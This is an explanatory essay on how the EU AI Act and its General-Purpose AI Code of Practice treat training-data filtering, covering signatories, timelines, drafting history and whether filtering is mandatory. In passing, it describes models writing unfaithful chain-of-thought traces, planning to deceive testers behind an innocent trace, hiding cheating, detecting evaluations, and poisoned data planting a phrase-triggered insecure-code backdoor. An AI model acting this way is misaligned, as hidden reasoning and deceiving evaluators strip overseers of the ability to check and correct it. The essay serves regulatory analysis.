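# Training-data filtering in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

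## What is the Code of Practice, and whom does it apply to?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The third, the Safety and Security chapter (the chapter), applies only to the few companies whose models are capable enough to fall into the Act's category of "systemic risk". The chapter lists examples of safety measures for those companies, the first of which is training-data filtering. Filtering means removing or altering selected material before a model is trained on it, in the hope that the model never learns, for instance, how to make a pathogen more infectious. How far this entry binds a company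 depends on the law behind the chapter and on whether the company has signed the chapter.

### Models with systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Critics found the Act's definition vague, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, later added a numerical threshold in its guidelines. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission considers whether training took at least 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) and what the model can generate.

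The most advanced general-purpose models fall into a higher category, models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the legal text as of 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify. It may have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can change that threshold as the technology develops. Article 52, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, lets providers contest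 the classification by arguing that their model's particular characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk.

Computation is a crude measure of danger, because the same threshold applies however heavily a developer filters its training data. The threshold does keep the category small. The European Commission wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that a handful of companies were developing such models, and that this might change.

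artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition of "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

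### What the Act requires of their providers

A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether or not it charges for the model. Providers can therefore include those that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

Under the first paragraph of *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties on top of those that apply to general-purpose models in general:

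- It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider must document that testing.
- It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
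- It must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models.
- It must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection, the last item in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), which sets the duties out side by side.

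None of the four duties mentions a specific technique. Filtering is relevant to the second duty because training data is part of a model's development and can be a source of risk, but the Act does not specify whether a provider should filter anything.

Codes of practice under Article 56 of the Act are meant to fill that gap by turning the general duty into concrete steps. A provider that follows a code can point to those steps when the AI Office asks how it complies. A provider can also follow a harmonised European standard, once one exists, and is then legally presumed to comply as far as the standard covers the duty. The Code carries no such presumption, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state at the outset of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models: Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that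 uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, under the second paragraph of Article 55 (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

### Who wrote the Code and who has signed it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, AI safety specialists, rightsholders and civil society groups. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 July 2025 in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, it followed three earlier drafts and missed a target of May 2025. The safety chapter opens with the names of the three chairs of the working groups that drafted it and their six vice-chairs. The chairs are Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher;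 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The European Commission found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, as did the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways.

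Kroet (2025) reported on that same day that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's current list has 21 names. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

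Meta, the most prominent company to refuse, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, are not on the list of signatories either, though their absence is weaker evidence of refusal than a public statement. Article 55 of the Act applies to any provider that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not it has signed. A provider that has no code or standard to rely on has to show by other means that it complies.

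The chapter has no practical effect on a signatory until that signatory provides a model with systemic risk. Many of the 21 signatories are small or specialised firms, so their number is a poor measure of the chapter's reach. The more than 180 organisations mentioned in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code of practice, on the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content.

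### When the rules began to apply

The duties of Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. This gave providers time to work with the Office on meeting the standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

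The EU amended the Act a week before enforcement began. The amending law, widely known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It is best known for its delays, which apply to the rules for "high-risk AI systems" and not to those for advanced models. High-risk systems are a separate category defined by what a system is for, such as a safety component in a regulated product. The rules for them now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Articles 51 to 55 and the start date for general-purpose models unchanged.

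It does change Article 56, by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal instrument. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need such formal approval. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its assessment. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, so the Code's practical role has not changed.

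One other passage of the Omnibus relates to filtering. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against this. The recital explaining the ban lists data cleaning first among the safeguards a provider could use. The ban starts on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems regardless of the size of the model inside them. It is not connected with the Code.

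### How the chapter works

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. For each model, it then follows the four steps that Samwald and colleagues set out in Measure 1.2. It identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model. It analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering other evidence and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its Framework. If they are not, it adds mitigations and returns to the first step. Safety mitigations reduce the risk from the model itself, while security mitigations protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. Filtering is a safety mitigation, and is the first of eight examples in Measure 5.1. The signatory must complete the whole process at least once before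 it places the model on the market. It also carries out lighter checks during development and monitors the model after release. It reports the outcome of the process to the AI Office in a Model Report.

Signatories have some freedom in the first step, because each compiles its own list of risks from broad types in an appendix. Four risks are compulsory whatever that exercise turns up:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:** the model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials, or makes the result worse.
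- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Filtering is most obviously useful for preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon. Building a weapon takes specialised knowledge, much of it in identifiable documents that a developer can try to keep out of the training data. It is much less clear which documents a developer would remove to stop a model from resisting shutdown.

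### How training-data filtering works

A developer builds a language model by training it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. The model's knowledge comes largely from that collection. Filtering removes unwanted material from the collection before training. A program scores every document for how likely it is to contain such material. The simplest version counts words from a list, such as the names of dangerous pathogens and laboratory techniques. A more discriminating version uses a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to tell hazardous text from harmless text. The developer sets a threshold, removes every document that scores above it (or only the offending passage), and trains the model on the rest.

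Both kinds of filter miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose a collection holds one million documents, 1,000 of which contain hazardous detail, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 950 hazardous documents and misses 50, but it also removes 9,990 harmless documents, which make up about nine in ten of its removals. If the developer raises the threshold so that the filter flags only 0.1% of harmless documents, the wrongful removals fall to 999, but the filter might then catch only 80% of the hazardous documents and miss 200. Harmless documents typically vastly outnumber hazardous ones, as they do here, so even a small error rate on harmless text removes a lot of it.

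Material the filter wrongly removes matters under the chapter as well as to the developer. A paper on vaccine design can look much like a paper on making a virus more dangerous, and a model trained on neither will be less useful to a medical researcher. For such cases, Samwald and colleagues encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and they concede that this precision takes more technical effort.

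Filtering also fits awkwardly into the four steps. They begin with a model and end, if necessary, with mitigations, but a developer has to filter the main body of training data before the model exists. If a signatory finds unacceptable risks in a finished model, it cannot remove documents from the training data without repeating the training, which may take another 10^25 operations or more for a model in this category. It therefore has to decide on filtering early, based on forecasts and its experience with earlier models. The Framework is the natural place for that decision. A signatory must use it to describe the mitigations it would need at each systemic risk tier, a measurable level of risk that it defines itself, and to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

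## What does the Code say about filtering training data?

Samwald and colleagues mention filtering training data once in the chapter. Measure 5.1 requires signatories to implement appropriate safety mitigations and lists eight examples, the first of which is "filtering and cleaning training data". They give the example of data that could lead to "undesirable model propensities such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". The glossary defines neither filtering nor cleaning.

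In ordinary use, filtering means discarding whole documents, while cleaning means altering those that remain, for instance by cutting a passage or repairing broken text. Developers already do a lot of both because cleaner data makes better models. Under the chapter, this routine work counts as a safety mitigation only if it helps reduce systemic risk to an acceptable level, the purpose of Commitment 5, so deleting duplicate web pages to save computing time does not count.

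### Unfaithful chain-of-thought traces

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and a trace is the record of one chain of thought. A trace is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Suppose a student asks a model a multiple-choice question and mentions that her professor favours option C. The model picks C and writes a derivation that never mentions the professor. If the model picks B when the student leaves out the remark, the remark probably decided the first answer, and the derivation was a justification after the fact.

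The drafters' wording is loose here, because it treats a trace, which is a piece of text, as an example of a propensity, which is a tendency. They probably meant the tendency to write unfaithful traces, in which case a developer would look for any data that encourages it. They may instead have meant unfaithful traces already in the training data. In practice the two readings overlap, because models learn how to reason largely from examples of reasoning. Developers train them on large numbers of worked solutions, many written by other models. Some writers of these solutions already knew the answer when they wrote the reasoning, and some of the models were themselves unfaithful. A model that imitates such material may learn to use reasoning to make an answer look good.

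This matters under the chapter because several of its provisions treat chains of thought as evidence. Signatories must give independent external evaluators access to the chains of thought of their most capable model versions, where these exist. Their own evaluation teams receive the same access as appropriate. One suggested way to show that a test is sound is to use reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'" and that evaluators can read. If a model plans to deceive its testers but its chain of thought shows an innocent plan, these checks become less useful and may give false reassurance. A systematically unfaithful trace could also fit the chapter's definition of deception, which includes behaviour that undermines oversight by producing false beliefs in others.

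Unfaithful traces are also hard to filter. A classifier can identify weapons-related documents by their words, but the wording of the derivation above doesn't reveal the problem, since every step may be correct. To detect it, a developer would have to run the same model again without the remark about the professor, which is impossible for text of unknown origin. A developer could more realistically exclude whole sources of traces, or keep only traces from models it has tested for faithfulness.

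Careless filtering could make the problem worse. If a developer deletes every sentence in which a model admits to cheating on a task, but keeps the solutions it obtained by cheating, the next model may learn to cheat without writing it down. The Code covers a related danger in its reporting provisions. It gives training on examples of bad behaviour in a way that makes future instances harder to identify as an example of a limitation that signatories should describe.

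### Does the wording cover hazardous knowledge?

The illustration does not mention the most familiar reason for filtering, which is to keep a model from learning how to make weapons. The chapter lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) separately as sources of risk. Knowledge of how to culture a pathogen is a capability, while unfaithful reasoning is a propensity. A signatory that wanted to avoid filtering biology papers might therefore argue that the drafters had only propensities in mind.

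The argument is weak, mainly because "e.g." only introduces an example. The words before it, "filtering and cleaning training data", do not restrict the subject of the data. Other entries in the list also give examples, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and it would be odd to conclude that refusals are the only change in behaviour that counts. The choice of "e.g." also looks deliberate, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set that may be extended. Had the drafters written "including", a developer that relied on filtering might have had to address at least unfaithful traces. As the line stands, a developer that removes only weapons-related documents is still using the mitigation it describes.

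The rest of the chapter also suggests that its examples of mitigation include filtering to reduce a model's capabilities, because it measures risk mainly by capability. Commitment 5 is about making systemic risks acceptable, and CBRN weapons are among the four risks that every signatory must assess. Appendix 1.3.1 lists 14 capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, beginning with offensive cyber capabilities and the capabilities relevant to CBRN weapons. Signatories must also define their systemic risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. A filter that stops a model from acquiring a dangerous capability could therefore keep it below a tier.

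Two of the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, support this reading. In one, signatories accept that the chapter should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The other calls for precise biosecurity methods, which makes sense only if some mitigations reduce capabilities.

The wording can also cover material that has little to do with weapons. The list of capabilities includes a model's ability to detect when it is being evaluated, so a developer might remove documents that describe how its safety tests work. Signatories must also draw on a set of examples when they compile their own list of risks. These examples include risks from child sexual abuse material, which a developer could reduce by removing such images from an image model's training data. The wording also covers filtering against other listed capabilities, such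 as long-horizon planning, but these don't come from any obvious set of documents, so there may be nothing sensible to filter.

### What the text leaves open

A developer that wanted to follow this line of Measure 5.1 to the letter would find very little to follow. It contains no indication of the following:

- **The stage of training.** A developer trains a model first on a vast general collection (pre-training) and then on much smaller sets of examples that shape its behaviour (fine-tuning). Commitment 5 applies to the whole life of the model, so filtering at either stage could qualify. Hazardous knowledge enters mostly in pre-training. The illustration fits fine-tuning at least as well, since that is where developers often use worked solutions, and a developer can repeat fine-tuning far more cheaply.
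- **The data.** The phrase "training data" could take in web pages, licensed books, users' conversations and text that other models generated. The chapter does not distinguish between them, or settle whether a signatory may rely on filtering that a supplier carried out.
- **The threshold.** There is no score above which a document must go, and no acceptable rate of missed documents or wrongful removals.
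- **The amount of removal.** A developer could remove a handful of laboratory protocols or most of virology. Both would be filtering.

The Code gives no figure for how much to filter, though it is precise about some other measures. It calls for encryption with at least 256-bit security for stored model parameters and suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. A single figure for filtering would be hard to defend because the right threshold depends on the risk, the quality of the classifier and how much useful material a developer would lose. The only general standard is that a mitigation must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

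The AI Office could narrow these gaps by issuing guidance, since signatories accept that they must read the chapter together with that guidance. In a statement published alongside the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs urged the Office to issue guidance continuously on how to comply and recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

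### The chapter's other passages on training data

Several other provisions also concern training data. They are easy to confuse with filtering, and some of them are considerably firmer.

| Passage | Purpose | Force |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure 5.1:** filtering and cleaning training data | To reduce the risk from the model itself | One of eight examples of safety mitigations |
| **Measure 3.1:** reviewing training data, for example for signs of poisoning or tampering | To gather information for the analysis of a risk | Signatories must gather relevant information; this is one of eight suggested methods |
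| **Appendix 3.4:** giving evaluators relevant training data | To help them design and carry out tests | Required, as appropriate to the risk and the type of test |
| **Glossary, "internal validity":** keeping test questions out of the training data | To keep test results accurate | Accurate results are required; this is one suggested way to show that they are accurate |
| **Appendix 4.4:** checking training data for signs of tampering | To reduce the risk of sabotage | Required, unless the signatory achieves the same objective by other means |
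| **Measure 7.1:** describing the training data in the Model Report | To inform the AI Office | Required, at a high level |

The checks for poisoning and tampering are meant to detect planted material. An attacker might, for example, add documents that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. A hazard filter is meant to detect material that is dangerous whoever wrote it, and most of that material is genuine. A virology paper in a respected journal, for instance, is hazardous to train on because it is accurate. A poisoned document may contain no hazardous information and so pass through a hazard filter. A developer could scan its collection for both in one pass, but it would need different classifiers, and success with one would be poor evidence of success with the other.

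The check for tampering is, a little surprisingly, the stricter provision. A signatory that skips it must adopt an equivalent safeguard, whereas one that skips filtering needs no specific substitute, provided that its safety mitigations are appropriate overall. This is because Appendix 4 sets specific objectives for security measures, while Measure 5.1 sets none for safety mitigations. The check is narrower in one respect, because the security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model.

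Keeping test questions out of the training data is technically filtering, but it is not a safety mitigation. A model that has seen the questions can score well from memory, which makes the result meaningless. Test creators therefore often put a distinctive string of characters, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find and remove those files. Samwald and colleagues mention respecting these strings as one sign of a sound evaluation.

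The provision on evaluators could help with checking a filter. An evaluator who knows what a model was trained on can design questions about subjects the developer meant to exclude. She would also want to see what the filter removed, to judge whether it removed the right documents. Appendix 3.4 refers only to "relevant training data", and documents filtered out before training are arguably not training data. A signatory could interpret the provision broadly and share those documents, or at least a sample, but the wording does not clearly require it.

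The Code's copyright provisions also restrict what goes into training data. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed signatories to respect machine-readable signals by which rightsholders opt out of data mining, and to make reasonable efforts to keep their web crawlers away from recognised piracy sites. Excluding pirated novels does not make a model safer with respect to pathogens, so these exclusions help meet Commitment 5 only if they also remove hazardous material.

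### How the wording developed

The drafters published three drafts before the final text, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The phrase "filtering and cleaning training data" comes first in the list in the second draft, the third draft and the final chapter, though the words around it changed with every version.

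In the November draft, Measure 12 covered both safety and security mitigations. Participants had only two weeks to comment, until 28 November, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). Some wanted more detail on which safety mitigations the Code required.

In response, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave safety mitigations their own commitment and listed six that signatories were "encouraged to consider implementing". The notes on changes present the list as new detail and give no sign that the drafters had relaxed an earlier filtering requirement. According to the notes, the list was not compulsory because the field was still developing and had few solutions that were known to work, and because a fixed set of mitigations might become "outdated (or worse, actively counterproductive)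 in the future". The drafters preferred to commit providers to mitigations in proportion to the risk and let them choose the methods.

That reasoning applies fairly well to filtering. A rule requiring every developer to remove a given category of text could quickly become obsolete as classifiers improved, or could harm medical research while adding little safety. The drawback is that respondents had asked which mitigations the Code required and instead received a list of things to consider.

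The third draft came closest to requiring filtering. Measure II.6.1 stated that signatories "shall, as necessary" to reduce systemic risks to acceptable levels, implement technical safety mitigations "such as" the seven on the list. "Shall" is much stronger than "encouraged to consider", but it applied to mitigations in general, and "such as" made filtering one option among several. The drafters' summary of changes described the mitigations added since December as "optional" ones for signatories to consider. Filtering was already on the list by then, but the same "shall" applied to it and to the additions, so it was probably optional too.

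The final version of the chapter, from July 2025, says signatories "will implement" appropriate safety mitigations and introduces the list, now eight items long, with the words "Examples of safety mitigations are". The drafters did not phrase filtering itself as a requirement at any point from December 2024 onwards. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) likewise interprets the final version as providing that appropriate mitigation "can include" filtering and cleaning training data.

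The final chapter adds the illustration about chains of thought and the check for tampering. The third draft had added models themselves to the insider threats that a developer must guard against, but its examples of safeguards were background checks, staff training and isolated computing environments. It treated training data, along with algorithms and code, as a secret to protect from theft. The final appendix's provisions against theft focus instead on the model's parameters, and the appendix treats training data as something an insider might corrupt.

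The drafters attached notes on changes to the second and third drafts, but not to the final chapter. In their statement, the chairs mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints only in general terms. The drafters may have chosen the illustration because readers would already think of weapons, while using filtering to shape a model's behaviour was less obvious. Or chains of thought may have become more important to their view of oversight, since the final list of mitigations also gained an entry on making them transparent. Neither explanation implies that the drafters wanted to exclude hazardous knowledge.

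IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara and Axel Voss, alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals on public transparency and weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. They also objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. The line on filtering is not a good example of such weakening, because the final version kept it and added an illustration.

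Another change did more to weaken the link between filtering and a signatory's plans. In December 2024, the drafters wrote that a developer could introduce mitigations once a model reached a risk tier, or use them to prevent it from getting there. Filtering before training is a clear case of prevention. The final chapter requires the Framework to describe only the mitigations that a signatory would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", and by then most training is usually over. Measure 4.2 also requires signatories to act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so the chapter still covers some prevention. A signatory that expects its next model to reach a tier could well filter its training data for that reason, but it would have to make that connection itself.

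## Is filtering a recommendation or an obligation?

Neither the AI Act nor the Code obliges every developer of a model with systemic risk to filter its training data. "Recommendation" is also slightly too strong a word, because the Code's final chapter only lists filtering as an example of a safety mitigation. A particular company can still have a duty to filter if no other mitigation would make its model's risks acceptable, if it promised to filter in its Framework, or if the Commission demands it.

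### Companies that have not signed

Article 55(2), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, makes the Code optional. Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) says that a provider that has not signed the Code should report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. This analysis would cover filtering under Measure 5.1, but a provider that does not filter would not have to treat this as a gap, because signatories do not have to filter either. It would have to show that its alternative, such as blocking dangerous answers, deals with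 the risk.

Companies that don't sign the Code are likely to face more questions about their training data. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. For signatories, the AI Office will focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that signs the Code but opts out of the safety chapter loses that advantage for its safety duties. It can sign that chapter later, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline for signing.

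Dastra, a compliance software vendor, describes the Code as a practical guide that creates no new legal obligations, which is accurate for companies in general. Filtering would have remained only an example in the Code even if the Commission had used its former power to give the Code "general validity within the Union".

### What a signatory promises

In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of another part of the chapter, Commitment 8, which concerns who within a company is responsible for managing risk. Its method is the usual one in EU law and works equally well for Measure 5.1, which the analysis does not interpret. The analysis begins with the ordinary meaning of the words (literal interpretation), then considers the surrounding text and related law (systematic interpretation) and the provision's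 purpose (teleological, or purposive, interpretation). It also considers the principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the second of which favours a reading that gives a provision practical effect.

Read literally, the Code commits signatories to implementing appropriate safety mitigations, taking into account how they release and distribute the model. It gives eight examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory can choose one, several, or a mitigation that isn't on the list.

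The opening commitment also sets a binding standard. Mitigations must be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the word "including" makes robustness a minimum. Every signatory must therefore meet this standard, whichever mitigations it picks. The drafters placed the binding standard next to a non-binding list, so it is hard to argue that they confused the two.

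The drafters used stronger wording for several other lists in the chapter, which supports this reading. The last column of the table shows what would follow if they had worded the list in Measure 5.1 the same way.

| Provision | Contents of the list | What a signatory must do with it | Effect on filtering if Measure 5.1 had the same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure 6.2** and Appendix 4 | Security mitigations | Implement them, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives | A developer that did not filter would need an equivalent substitute |
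| **Measure 8.1** | Ways to allocate responsibility for risk | Nothing, but a signatory that follows the whole list, as appropriate to its risks, presumptively fulfils the measure | A developer that filtered and did everything else on the list could presume that its mitigations were adequate |
| **Measure 3.5** | Methods of monitoring a model after release | Take them into account | A developer would have to consider filtering, but could reject it |
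| **Measure 5.1** | Safety mitigations, including filtering | Nothing specific | No change |

The most telling comparison is with security, where a signatory must justify in its Model Report any substitutes it uses for certain measures. The Code does not ask for substitutes for the safety mitigations, which appear a page earlier.

A company that assigns responsibilities as Measure 8.1 suggests can presume that it has done enough. Filtering carries no such presumption, so the AI Office may still find a company's mitigations inadequate, however thoroughly the company filters its data. Filtering's place on the list protects a developer only from the objection that filtering is not a safety mitigation at all.

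Measure 5.1 does not require a signatory to consider filtering, although Measure 3.5 requires it to consider monitoring methods. In practice, a signatory that had never thought about filtering would struggle to explain why its chosen mitigations were appropriate. But the words "examples of" introduce both the mitigations in Measure 5.1 and the signs of a healthy risk culture in Measure 8.3. One of those signs is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable with raising concerns. Few people would conclude that every signatory must run anonymous surveys, which suggests that filtering is not mandatory either.

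### When other mitigations are not enough

The case for an obligation rests mainly on the chapter's purpose. In recital (i), signatories recognise that interpreting the chapter in light of that purpose is "particularly important" when AI is developing so quickly. If filtering is the only way to make a given model's risks acceptable, a signatory that doesn't filter breaks its commitment to implement appropriate mitigations, even though filtering is only an example of such a mitigation.

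Open-weight models are the most realistic case in which filtering becomes, in effect, an obligation. Suppose a signatory plans to publish the parameters of a model that it expects to be good enough at biology to help a novice make a pathogen. After publication, the signatory can't monitor what people ask the model or cut off those who misuse it, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. That weakens several of the other mitigations on the list. If the signatory has evidence that filtering would make the risk acceptable, and has nothing else that would, Measure 5.1 effectively requires it to filter.

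Even this company is not obliged to filter, because Measure 4.2 only forbids it to proceed while the risk is unacceptable. It could instead keep the parameters private and rely on monitoring, or release a less capable model. For a company whose whole business is publishing open-weight models, however, having these alternatives may differ little from being obliged to filter.

A broader argument would extend the duty to companies that do have other mitigations. It starts from three definitions in the glossary:

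- **Appropriate** means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by way of best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative.
- **Best practice** means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time.
- **State of the art** means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

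In recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often require" them to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. Safety measures for language models rarely rule anything out conclusively, so this exception is hard to meet. If filtering is the state of the art for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model, the AI Office could argue that a signatory should filter even if its existing mitigations look reasonable.

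One line on the Commission's web page about the Code gives this argument limited support. It describes the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices" for managing systemic risks, and filtering is among the practices the chapter names. But the line describes the chapter as a whole, and the list in Measure 5.1 also includes "other emerging safety mitigations", some of which may not work yet.

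Recital (a) is also weaker than it first appears, because it says "often" rather than "always" and because under EU law a recital can help to interpret a provision but cannot create a duty that the provision lacks. The drafters also wrote "at least state-of-the-art" into the measures on model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation, but only "appropriate" into Measure 5.1. A signatory could reasonably reply that the drafters would have used the same words there if they had wanted the same standard for every safety mitigation.

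It is also unclear who decides which measures are state of the art. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to identify them or how to settle competing claims. It argues that providers' own practice should not determine which measures qualify, and that the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, should validate them instead.

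Best practice depends on what providers accept, so if they all declined to filter, filtering could not become best practice. It could still become the state of the art if outside researchers showed that it worked. Widespread filtering would not by itself make it best practice, because providers filter for many reasons, including model quality, and best practice requires them to accept a method as the best way to deal with systemic risk.

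Eder and colleagues propose three tests, which they base on precedents in EU law. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same memo, explains each of them. They have no legal force, but they give a fair idea of where a dispute over filtering would lie:

- **Availability:** providers must be able to adopt the method. Filtering passes easily for a model that a company has yet to train, and much less easily for one it has finished. A developer could keep some details of its filter secret, because the proposal allows partial disclosure where full disclosure would raise security concerns.
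- **Proportionality:** the method should strike the best balance between effectiveness and burden. Uncertain or elevated risks can justify a more demanding method. The result for filtering would depend on how much useful science the filter removes as well as on what it costs to run.
- **Verifiability:** outsiders must be able to scrutinise the evidence, which means transparent documentation and, for experiments, reproducible results. This is probably the hardest test for filtering, since few outsiders can afford to train a large model twice, with and without the filtered documents. They can repeat the experiment on smaller models, but would then have to show that the results carry over.

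The chapter's proportionality principle also limits the argument that filtering is obligatory. Recital (c) calls for mitigation in proportion to the systemic risk at the relevant point in the model's lifecycle. A developer whose model is poor at biology would have little reason to remove much of the biology from its training data, even if filtering were the most advanced method available. The definition of "appropriate" also includes the word "necessary", and EU courts generally treat a measure as necessary only if no less burdensome one would achieve the same aim. A signatory with an equally effective but less burdensome alternative could therefore argue that filtering is unnecessary.

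Recital (f) supports such alternatives. If a provider can demonstrate "equal or superior" safety by more efficient means, the signatories recognise that its method advances the state of the art. This also resolves an apparent conflict with recital (a). A company that replaces filtering with something equally safe and more efficient is not using a less advanced method, so it need not rule out the risk conclusively. It must still demonstrate equal safety, and merely asserting that its refusals work well would not do that.

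The principle of *effet utile*, that a text should be read so that each provision has effect, adds little to either side. Compulsory filtering would make the words "examples" and "and/or" meaningless, but letting a signatory ignore filtering even when nothing else worked would do the same to the promise of appropriate mitigations. Both keep their meaning if a signatory may choose its mitigations freely as long as they are appropriate. The case for a duty to filter is weak when a company keeps its model on its own servers and has strong safeguards there. It is fairly strong, provided that filtering works, for a company that publishes the parameters of a model with dangerous biological capabilities.

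### Promises in the Framework

The Code leaves the choice of mitigation open, but a signatory can also make filtering an obligation by writing it into its Framework. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory describes its current and planned measures there, and Measure 1.2 commits it to implement "the processes and measures outlined in their Framework".

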